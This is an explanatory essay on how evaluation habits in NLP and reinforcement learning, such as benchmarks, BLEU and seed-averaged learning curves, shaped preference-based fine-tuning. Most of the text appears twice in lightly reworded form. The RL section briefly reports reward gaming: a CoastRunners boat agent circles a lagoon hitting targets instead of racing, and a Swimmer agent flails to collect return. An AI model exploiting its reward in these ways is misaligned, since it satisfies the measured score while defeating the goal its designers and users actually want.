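# How evaluation practices in natural language processing and reinforcement learning shaped preference-based fine-tuning

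## How each field judged success before preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning is a family of methods that train a language model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model toward the kind of answer people pick. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Developers often call the resulting model "aligned", meaning roughly that it does what its users or makers want.

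Preference-based fine-tuning draws on two research fields. Natural language processing (NLP) studies how computers handle human language, and reinforcement learning (RL) studies how a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. By the mid-2010s, the two fields had different ways of showing that a system worked. NLP researchers ran their systems on shared sets of test items and published the scores, while RL researchers let an agent learn and plotted how much reward it collected. These practices may have affected which measurements the developers of preference fine-tuning trusted, which failures they missed, and what people felt entitled to claim about a model that scored well.

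The influence of evaluation practices on preference-based fine-tuning is a historical hypothesis, and there are other explanations for how the method developed. Comparisons are easier to collect than ideal answers, companies wanted a product that people would like, and some of the method's inventors were motivated by concern about AI safety. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026) offers a broader explanation, in which the difference between natural language processing and reinforcement learning hardly matters. It treats preference tuning and benchmarks as products of one "optimization culture", the conviction that measurable improvement along preset axes is all there is to value. This fits the fact that both fields reduced success to a single number, but it does not explain why the numbers went wrong in different ways. Explaining that requires looking at how each field produced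 them.

### How the training works

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the basic recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Next, they collect human comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In RL, the language model being adjusted is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

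The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. Nobody tells it what number an answer deserves. It learns from the comparisons alone, by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 1 point above answer B, the formula predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. At a gap of 1, this loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so surprising choices change the scores more. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A score therefore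 shows only how an answer compares with others, and two terrible answers can differ by as much as two excellent ones.

In the last step developers do not maximize the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

penalized reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ref(y|x)]

Here x is the request, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and ref(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it. The constant β sets how large the penalty for drift is. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, β is 0.1 and the log ratio is 5, so the policy is about 148 times as likely as the starting model to write that answer. The penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which leaves 1.5. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far training has moved a model. Hua and Raley point out that this heavily penalizes the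 policy for writing what the starting model would almost never have written, but barely penalizes it for no longer writing what the starting model wrote only now and then.

The early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximize the reward. PPO samples answers from the policy, computes the penalized reward of each, and compares it with a separate estimate of the expected reward. It raises the probability of answers that score above the estimate and lowers the probability of those that score below it, while limiting how far the probabilities can move in a single update. The KL penalty separately restrains how far the policy moves from the starting model over the whole of training.

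### Shared tests in natural language processing

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 members of the NLP field for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The senior ones recalled a time before scores, when the community was small and funded by "patient money" from DARPA, the research agency of the US defense department, which asked for no deliverables. Groups showed toy demonstrations, and colleagues judged them by watching. One interviewee described the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that?" Everybody knew everybody, and researchers often relied on personal trust where they would later use standard tests.

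The change came largely from DARPA, which funded the research. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years and had not come close to delivering, so DARPA staff had to work out whether anything was improving at all. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) dates the agency's answer, which came to be known as the Common Task Framework, to the late 1980s. Everyone worked on the same concrete problem with the same public training data, and the organizers scored the systems on data that nobody had seen. A benchmark in this sense has four parts: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entries.

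Interviewees placed the turn to benchmarks later, in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One recalled that "the climb started" to raise scores on the Penn Treebank after its release in 1993. Another credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, with a yearly demand to "show me the metrics." This later date is compatible with the earlier one, because a funder can adopt a rule well before most researchers feel bound by it. The interviewees disagreed about the cause. Some pointed to the arrival of methods from statistics and machine learning, and others to the field's growth, because thousands of researchers cannot keep track of progress through acquaintances. The memories of 26 people, recruited partly on one another's recommendation, are not enough to settle the question, but they make it hard to credit the funder alone.

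A score on held-out data estimates how often a system will err on new items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out sufficient conditions for that inference: the evaluation items played no part in building the system, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. These conditions are not enough to conclude that a system that makes few errors on the questions understands English. That conclusion requires further assumptions and evidence for them.

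Evaluation is easiest when each item has one right label, but translation and summarization have no single right output. Asking people to grade thousands of texts after every change to a system is slow and expensive, so NLP researchers used automatic metrics that compare a system's text with one or more human-written references. BLEU, introduced for translation in 2002, counts how many of the system's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the references. It caps the credit for repeated words, pools the counts over the entire test set, and takes the geometric mean of the four proportions. Because a system could score well by writing very little, BLEU also multiplies the result by a penalty of e^(1 − r/c) when the output length c is below the reference length r. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the system's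 text. Its common forms count single words, pairs of words or the longest sequence that the two share.

An invented example shows how such counting can misjudge meaning. If the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal on Monday", a system that writes "the committee rejected the proposal on Tuesday" matches six of seven words, five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four four-word sequences. On its own, the sentence gets a BLEU score of about 0.81, even though the day is wrong. A system that writes "on Monday the panel turned down the plan" has the facts right, but it matches only four of eight words, one pair and no longer sequence, so its BLEU score is zero. Pooling the counts over a large test set reduces the effect of such cases, but overlap with a reference is still only a proxy for meaning. Within about a year of BLEU's appearance, researchers were disputing how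 well these metrics agreed with human judges, and machine translation researchers came to test their metrics against human judgments regularly. Other researchers soon trained systems directly on the metrics.

By the late 2010s, GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks with a joint leaderboard, had come to typify how natural language processing judged success. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, report that the best systems soon approached or passed measured human performance on all nine tasks. When the organizers assembled a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019, they had to reject most of the tasks submitted because the model BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. Eight tasks with room for improvement remained, but by 2021 systems had no room left to improve on those either. Yet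 the same systems could fail badly on simple examples written to test the skills that the leaderboards were supposed to measure.

Bowman had himself co-authored a benchmark, GLUE. He and Dahl distinguish a task, the skill a model should show, from a benchmark, which tests that skill with particular texts, a dataset and a scoring rule. They concede that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task. They set four criteria for a benchmark: good scores should imply good performance on the task, the labels should be correct, there should be enough items to detect the differences that matter, and the test should not favor models with harmful social biases. In their view, no benchmark for a broad and difficult language task met all four.

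The point about labels is the most relevant to preference fine-tuning. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the items in several datasets for textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) are significantly ambiguous. On such items, a model can learn to predict the most common answer, while each human in the comparison gives a personal judgment. The model can then outscore the humans and be reported as "superhuman". A reward model fitted to preferences has the same problem, because it learns what annotators usually pick, even though two sensible people can want different answers.

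Bowman and Dahl also showed that progress is harder to detect when accuracy is already near 100%. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes a twentieth of the errors, and a test set of a few thousand items can usually detect it. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, but by their estimate it takes about a hundred times as much data to detect. One popular remedy was to keep only the test items that current models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl thought this was a poor fix because a new model could then rank higher by making different mistakes rather than fewer.

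*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) criticizes leaderboard rankings, using the economic concept of utility to compare what raises a model's rank with what makes the model useful to the people who run it. Any gain in accuracy has some value to users, but it improves a model's rank only if the model passes a rival. Rankings also do not account for size, energy use or delay, or for how well a model handles unusual inputs and whether it treats groups of people equally, unless the test includes them. In the paper's example, a simple word-count baseline scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and the top system 92%. Many users would be happy with a small, fast model that scores 85%, but nobody has a competitive reason to build one.

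The two authors accept that their argument has limits. People did build more efficient models even though no leaderboard required them to. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding. The two authors recommend only that leaderboards require entrants to report measures such as size and speed, so that users can re-rank the models for themselves. They also mention in passing a weakness that matters more here. A team that resubmits often enough can tune its system to a hidden test set using only the scores that come back.

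Some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed defended benchmarks. One said that comparing results had "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and others thought that measurement had freed the field from elegant methods that did not work. Others regretted that ideas with poor early scores, including neural networks, had not received funding. Nearly all the interviewees found benchmarks increasingly insufficient, though many still thought them necessary. One said the immediate goal of a typical paper was to "get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table". Criticism has grown since then; *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks, and more than half dated from 2023 or later.

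### Return and learning curves in reinforcement learning

An RL agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a reward and repeats. The quantity to maximize is the return, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

In CartPole, a classic reinforcement learning exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, so with no discounting the return is the number of steps before it falls. Because a programmer wrote this rule into the simulator, no annotator had to interpret anything, and two laboratories running the same simulator would calculate the same return for the same episode.

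Researchers in deep RL, which uses neural networks as policies, worked on common suites of environments. The Arcade Learning Environment offered more than fifty Atari 2600 games. For continuous movement, researchers used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learned to control simple bodies such as Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. The standard evidence was a learning curve, which plotted return against training steps and was averaged over a few runs that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness. Researchers judged a new algorithm better if its curve rose faster or ended higher.

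In most of this work, researchers trained and tested agents in the same environment. A typical Atari protocol averaged the scores from the last episodes of training. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) explains the rationale. RL researchers mainly want a method that produces good policies, rather than a good Atari player, and they use the games as a proxy for problems that are harder to specify. The algorithm should therefore carry over to new problems, and the proper held-out test would be another environment. To an NLP researcher, the practice looks like testing on the training data, and some later suites did hold out game levels for testing.

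The same three authors then ran a test of that kind. OpenAI's Gym and DeepMind's Control Suite each include a widely used version of the Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward. The versions differ in one joint, in the scale of the reward, and in whether the episode ends when the robot falls over. The algorithm SAC solved the Gym version but struggled with DeepMind's. Two other algorithms, which learn a model of the environment during training, matched or beat SAC on the Gym version but earned no reward on DeepMind's. The ranking of the algorithms therefore depended on which version was used. Voelcker and colleagues remark that NLP and image classification have an active subfield on whether benchmarks represent the problems of interest, and that RL mostly lacks this discussion.

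RL researchers did discuss noise at length. In the central paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). If the groups had been labelled as a new method and a baseline, the difference would have been publishable.

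*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a follow-up on the statistics, reports that every deep RL paper Henderson's team reviewed, including the team's own, had used five seeds or fewer. Some groups had also run many trials and reported only the best few.

Besides random seeds, the choice of implementation and network size also affected reinforcement learning results. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings. The original code reached a final return of about 1,939, while the other two reached 834 and 205. An author who wanted a weak baseline could therefore choose one without breaking any rule. On Hopper, PPO averaged about 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a much larger one. Henderson and colleagues recommended running many seeds, testing for significance, publishing the code and reporting every setting.

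*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem with tuning, which it calls "tune-and-report". Researchers search for the settings that work best on an environment, then run those settings with several seeds and publish the average. The error bars cover only the final runs, so the published result doesn't show how much effort or luck the search involved. In the paper's extreme case, an "algorithm" treats every parameter of the policy as a setting to tune. The algorithm then gets a perfect score even though the search did all the learning.

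Four years after Henderson's paper, the number of runs had barely changed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that researchers typically used 3 to 10 runs per task, mainly because more runs required too much compute. Five runs on each of fifty-odd Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They chose a benchmark that needs less compute, Atari 100k, which allows an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games, and trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each. Then they repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

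Published medians were far above or below the values obtained from many runs, and one pair of algorithms had probably been ranked in the wrong order. In another comparison, the difference came from the scoring procedure. The team behind the algorithm CURL had used a procedure that included taking a maximum over evaluations, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored an older rival the same way, it came out well ahead of CURL. This benchmark needed closer to 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. Few groups could run that many, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single figures, along with an average over the middle half of the scores, which a few games with extreme scores cannot distort.

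This advice now appears in textbooks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and tells readers to run several seeds and save enough detail to repeat each run. Practice has been slower to change. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) found that many highly cited papers still used one, three or five seeds, and they estimated that trustworthy intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. They doubt that the field will ever use that much, and would rather see more small, controlled experiments on why an algorithm works.

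A return can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, a problem that running more seeds does not fix. Henderson's team found an example in Swimmer, a task in which a simulated snake-like body is supposed to swim forward. An agent can curl up and flail without properly swimming and still collect a return of about 130. In their experiments, PPO averaged 107 on this task, and only one of the four algorithms they tested averaged above 130. Because a flailing agent's learning curve climbs and levels off like any other, they urged researchers to show videos of the learned behavior alongside the returns.

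*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a famous example from the video game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish a boat race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect racing skill and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

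DeepMind (2020) later gave the standard diagnosis that the points were a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to make the real goal easier to learn. Unless shaping rewards have a particular mathematical form, they can change which policy is best, and here they made circling better than racing. The agent had therefore succeeded by the benchmark's own rule. People noticed the failure because they watched the agent play and already knew what a boat race was for. OpenAI's post listed human feedback on the quality of whole episodes among the remedies, and a very small amount of it might have been enough to stop the circling. The post framed the failure as a safety problem, which is a reason to take seriously the safety researchers' own account of why they turned to human preferences, and not to explain that turn entirely by the field's habits.

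### Where the two fields really differed

RL, like NLP, had benchmarks as well as rewards. Atari and MuJoCo had fixed tasks, agreed scores and published comparisons. In the 2024 survey of RL papers from one leading conference, 91% of those with experiments relied on performance evaluation. Researchers in both fields competed for the top scores and tuned their systems heavily to get them. The fields differed in three ways that matter for preference fine-tuning.

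One difference between the fields was what researchers held out for evaluation. NLP researchers held out test items, so that a model that had only memorized its training data would score poorly. RL researchers usually tested an agent in the same environment it was trained in and changed only the random seed. Faced with a fine-tuned model, an NLP researcher would tend to ask how well it handles new requests, while an RL researcher would tend to ask whether the result holds when training is repeated.

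The two fields also differed in what they treated as the truth. In NLP it was labels and reference texts produced by people, and researchers knew from experience that people make careless mistakes, write ambiguously and disagree. In RL it was the reward function, which Lambert describes as a static part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. The function could reward the wrong thing, as with the boat, but its rewards could not be noisy or mistaken measurements of the truth, because the function defined the truth.

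The last difference seems to me the most important for what followed: whether anyone expected the score to survive being optimized.

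## How each field judged success before preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model toward the kind of answer that people pick. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Developers often call the resulting model "aligned", meaning roughly that it does what its users or makers want.

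Preference-based fine-tuning draws on natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle human language, and reinforcement learning (RL), which studies how a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. By the mid-2010s, the two fields had different customs for showing that a system worked. NLP researchers ran their systems on shared sets of test items and published the scores. RL researchers let an agent learn and plotted how much reward it collected. These customs may have affected which measurements the developers of preference-based fine-tuning trusted, which failures they missed, and what people felt entitled to claim about a model that scored well.

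The claim that evaluation practices in the two fields shaped preference-based fine-tuning is a historical hypothesis, and there are competing explanations. Comparisons are often easier to collect than ideal answers, companies wanted a product that people would like, and some of the method's inventors developed it out of concern about AI safety. Hua and Raley (2026) offer a broader interpretation in which the difference between the two fields hardly matters. In *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, they treat both preference tuning and benchmarks as products of one "optimization culture", the conviction that value consists only of measurable improvement along preset axes. Their interpretation fits the fact that both fields reduced success to a single number, but it does not explain why the numbers went wrong in different ways. Explaining that requires looking at how each field produced them.

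### How the training works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the basic recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow requests. Then they collect human comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. In RL, the language model being adjusted is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

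The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. Nobody supplies the correct number for an answer. The scores come from the comparisons alone, by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 1 point above answer B, the formula predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. At a gap of 1, that loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so surprising choices change the scores more. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. Two terrible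 answers can therefore differ by as much as two excellent ones, and a score of 2.0 doesn't show on its own whether an answer is good.

In the last step developers do not maximize the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

penalized reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ref(y|x)]

Here x is the request, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and ref(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it. The constant β sets how heavily drift is penalized. If the log ratio for an answer is 5, the policy is about 148 times as likely as the starting model to write it. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5, so an answer that scores 2.0 is left with 1.5. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far training has moved a model. Hua and Raley point out that the penalty is very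 large when the policy writes what the starting model would almost never have written, but close to zero when it stops writing what the starting model wrote only now and then.

The early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to maximize the penalized reward. In outline, PPO samples answers from the policy, computes the penalized reward of each, and compares it with a separate prediction of that reward. It raises the probability of answers that beat the prediction and lowers the probability of those that fell short, while limiting how far the probabilities can move in a single update. This limit is distinct from the KL penalty, which restrains how far the policy moves from the starting model over the whole of training.

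### Shared tests in natural language processing

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). The senior ones remembered a time before scores, when the field was a small community funded by "patient money" from DARPA, the US defense department's research agency, which asked for no deliverables. Groups showed toy demonstrations, and colleagues judged them by watching. One interviewee gave the performance metric of the day as "Oh my God it does that?" Everybody knew everybody, and researchers relied largely on personal trust where they would later rely on standard tests.

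The change came largely from DARPA, which funded the research. Researchers had promised machine translation and object recognition within a few years and had not come close, so DARPA staff had to find out whether anything was improving. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) dates the agency's solution, the Common Task Framework, to the late 1980s. Everyone worked on the same problem with the same public training data, and the organizers scored the systems on data withheld from participants. A benchmark in this sense has four parts: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entries.

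Interview participants placed the rise of benchmarks later, in the late 1990s and early 2000s. One recalled that "the climb started" to raise scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, after its release in 1993. Another credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, with demanding "show me the metrics" every year. The later dates are compatible with the earlier one, since a funder can adopt a rule well before most researchers feel bound by it. The interviewees also disagreed about the cause. Some pointed to the arrival of methods from statistics and machine learning, and others to the field's growth, because thousands of researchers cannot keep track of progress through acquaintances. The memories of 26 people, recruited partly on one another's recommendation, are not enough to settle the cause, but they make it hard to credit the funder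 alone.

A score on held-out data estimates how often a system will err on new items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for that inference: the evaluation items played no part in building the system, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. These conditions don't justify concluding that a system that makes few errors on these questions understands English. That conclusion requires further assumptions, and evidence for them.

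The scheme works most easily where each item has one right label. Translation and summarization have no single right output, and asking people to grade thousands of texts after every change to a system is slow and expensive. NLP researchers therefore used automatic metrics that compare a system's text with one or more reference texts written by people. BLEU, introduced for translation in 2002, measures what proportion of the system's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the references. It caps the credit for repeated words, pools the counts over the entire test set, and takes the geometric mean of the four proportions. Because a system could score well by writing very little, BLEU also multiplies the result by a penalty of e^(1 − r/c) when the output length c is below the reference length r. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, instead mostly measures how much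 of the reference appears in the system's text. Its common forms count single words, pairs of words or the longest sequence that the two texts share.

BLEU can give a high score to a translation with a factual error and a low score to a correct one, because it uses overlap with a reference as a stand-in for meaning. Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal on Monday". A system that writes "the committee rejected the proposal on Tuesday" gets the day wrong but matches six of seven words, five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four runs of four. Scored alone, the sentence gets a BLEU of about 0.81. A system that writes "on Monday the panel turned down the plan" has the facts right but matches only four of eight words, one pair and no longer run, so its BLEU is zero. Pooling over a large test set reduces the effect of such cases but doesn't remove their cause.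 Within about a year of BLEU's appearance, researchers were disputing how well it agreed with human judges. Machine translation researchers came to test their metrics regularly against human judgments, and some researchers went on to train systems directly on the metrics.

By the late 2010s, GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks with a joint leaderboard, had come to represent NLP's benchmark culture. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, report that the best systems soon approached or passed measured human performance on all nine tasks. When the organizers assembled a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in 2019, they had to reject most of the tasks researchers submitted because the model BERT already matched a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. The eight remaining tasks had room for improvement, but systems had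 used it up by 2021. Yet the same systems could fail badly on simple examples that tested the same skills.

Bowman had helped create GLUE, so he was criticizing a practice he had contributed to. He and Dahl distinguish a task, which is a skill a model should show, from a benchmark, which ties the task to particular texts, a dataset and a scoring rule. They concede that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task. They set four criteria for a benchmark: good scores should imply good performance on the task, the labels should be correct, there should be enough items to detect the differences that matter, and the test should not favor models with harmful social biases. In their view, no benchmark for a broad and difficult language task met all four.

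The point about labels applies most directly to preference-based fine-tuning. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the items in several datasets for textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) are significantly ambiguous. On such items, a model can learn to predict the most common answer, while each human in the comparison gives a personal judgment. The model then scores higher, and its makers report superhuman performance. A reward model fitted to preferences has much the same problem, because it is trained to predict what annotators usually pick, and sensible people can want different answers.

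Bowman and Dahl also considered how much test data it takes to detect progress when accuracy is already near 100%. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes a twentieth of the errors, and a test set of a few thousand items is usually enough to detect it. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, but by their account takes about a hundred times as much data to detect. One popular remedy was to keep only the items that current models get wrong. They thought this a poor fix because a new model could rank higher by making different mistakes rather than fewer.

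Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used the economic concept of utility to compare what raises a model's place on a leaderboard with what makes it useful to someone who has to run it. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but a gain counts on the leaderboard only if it moves the model past a rival. Size, energy use and delay don't lower a model's rank, and coping with unusual inputs or treating groups of people equally doesn't raise it unless the test includes them. In their illustration, a simple word-count baseline gets 78% on some task, an older neural network 81% and the top system 92%. Many users would be happy with a small, fast model at 85%, but nobody has a competitive reason to build one.

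Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that their argument has limits. People built more efficient models even without a leaderboard incentive. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT and kept 97% of its language understanding. The two recommend only that leaderboard organizers require entrants to report figures such as size and speed, so that users can re-rank the models themselves. Another weakness of leaderboards, which they mention in passing, matters more here. A team that resubmits often enough can tune its system to a test set it has never seen, using only the scores it gets back.

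Several of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed defended benchmarks. One said that comparing results had "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and others thought that measurement had freed the field from elegant methods that did not work. Others regretted that ideas with poor early scores, including neural networks, had not received funding. Many still thought benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. One described the immediate goal of a typical paper as to "get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table". The criticism has grown since. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, and more than half of them dated from 2023 or later.

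### Return and learning curves in reinforcement learning

An RL agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a reward and repeats. The quantity to maximize is the return, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1

In CartPole, a classic exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, so with no discounting the return is the number of steps before it falls. A programmer wrote that rule into the simulator, so no annotator had to interpret anything, and two laboratories running the same simulator would calculate the same return for the same episode.

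Researchers in deep RL, which uses neural networks as policies, tested their algorithms on shared suites of environments. The Arcade Learning Environment offered more than fifty Atari 2600 games. For continuous movement, researchers used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learned to move simple bodies such as Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. The standard evidence was a learning curve that plotted return against training steps, averaged over a few runs that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness. Researchers considered a new algorithm better if its curve rose faster or ended higher.

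Most of this work trained and tested agents in the same environment. A typical Atari protocol averaged the scores from the last episodes of training. To an NLP researcher this looks like testing on the training data, and some later suites did reserve game levels for testing. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) explain the rationale for the RL custom in *Can we hop in general?*. RL researchers care less about getting a good Atari player than about finding a method that produces good policies, and they use the games as a proxy for problems that are harder to specify. Since the algorithm, rather than any one trained policy, is what should generalize, the proper held-out test would be another environment.

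Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton compared algorithms on two widely used versions of the Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forward. One version comes from OpenAI's Gym collection and the other from DeepMind's Control Suite. They differ in one joint, in the scale of the reward, and in whether the episode ends when the robot falls over. The algorithm SAC solved the Gym version and struggled with DeepMind's. Two other algorithms, which learn a model of the environment as they go, did at least as well as SAC on Gym but got no reward on DeepMind's version. The ranking of the algorithms therefore depended on which version was used. Voelcker and colleagues say that NLP and image classification have an active subfield on whether benchmarks represent the problems of interest, and that RL mostly lacks this discussion.

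RL researchers did discuss noise at length. In the central paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.0016). The difference would have been publishable if the two groups had been presented as a new method and a baseline.

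*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a statistical follow-up to the work of Henderson's team, reports that every deep RL paper the team reviewed, including its own, used five seeds or fewer. Some groups also ran many trials and reported only the best few.

Results also depended on the implementation and the network size, not just the random seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings. The original code reached a final return of about 1,939, the second 834 and the third 205. An author could therefore choose a weak baseline without breaking any rule. On Hopper, PPO averaged about 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a much larger one. Henderson and colleagues advised researchers to run many seeds, test for significance, publish their code and report every setting.

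*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem with tuning, which it calls "tune-and-report". Researchers search for the settings that work best on an environment, then run those settings with several seeds and publish the average. The error bars cover only the final runs, so the published results don't show how much effort or luck the search involved. In the paper's extreme case, an "algorithm" treats every parameter of the policy as a setting to tune, and is credited with the resulting policy even though the search did all the learning.

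Four years after Henderson's paper, the number of runs had changed little. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs per task was the norm, mainly because of the computing time required. Five runs on each of fifty-odd Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time. They chose a benchmark that needs less computation, Atari 100k, which allows an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games, and trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each. Then they repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

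Published medians turned out to be far above or below the values computed from many runs, and one pair of algorithms may well have been ranked in the wrong order. In another comparison, the difference came from the scoring procedure. The reported results for an algorithm called CURL involved taking a maximum over evaluations, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored an older rival the same way, the rival came out well ahead. Reliable comparisons on this benchmark needed closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be plenty. Reliably detecting a true 10% improvement from the median took about 100. Few groups could do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single figures, along with an average over the middle half of the scores, which a few games with extreme scores cannot distort.

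Textbooks now include this advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and tells readers to run several seeds and save enough detail to repeat each run. But Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, observe that few researchers adopted the more rigorous methods, which are complicated and computationally demanding. Highly cited papers had used one, three or five seeds, and trustworthy confidence intervals would have taken at least 20 to 50 times more computing. Jordan and colleagues doubt that the field will ever use that much, and would prefer more small, controlled experiments on why an algorithm works.

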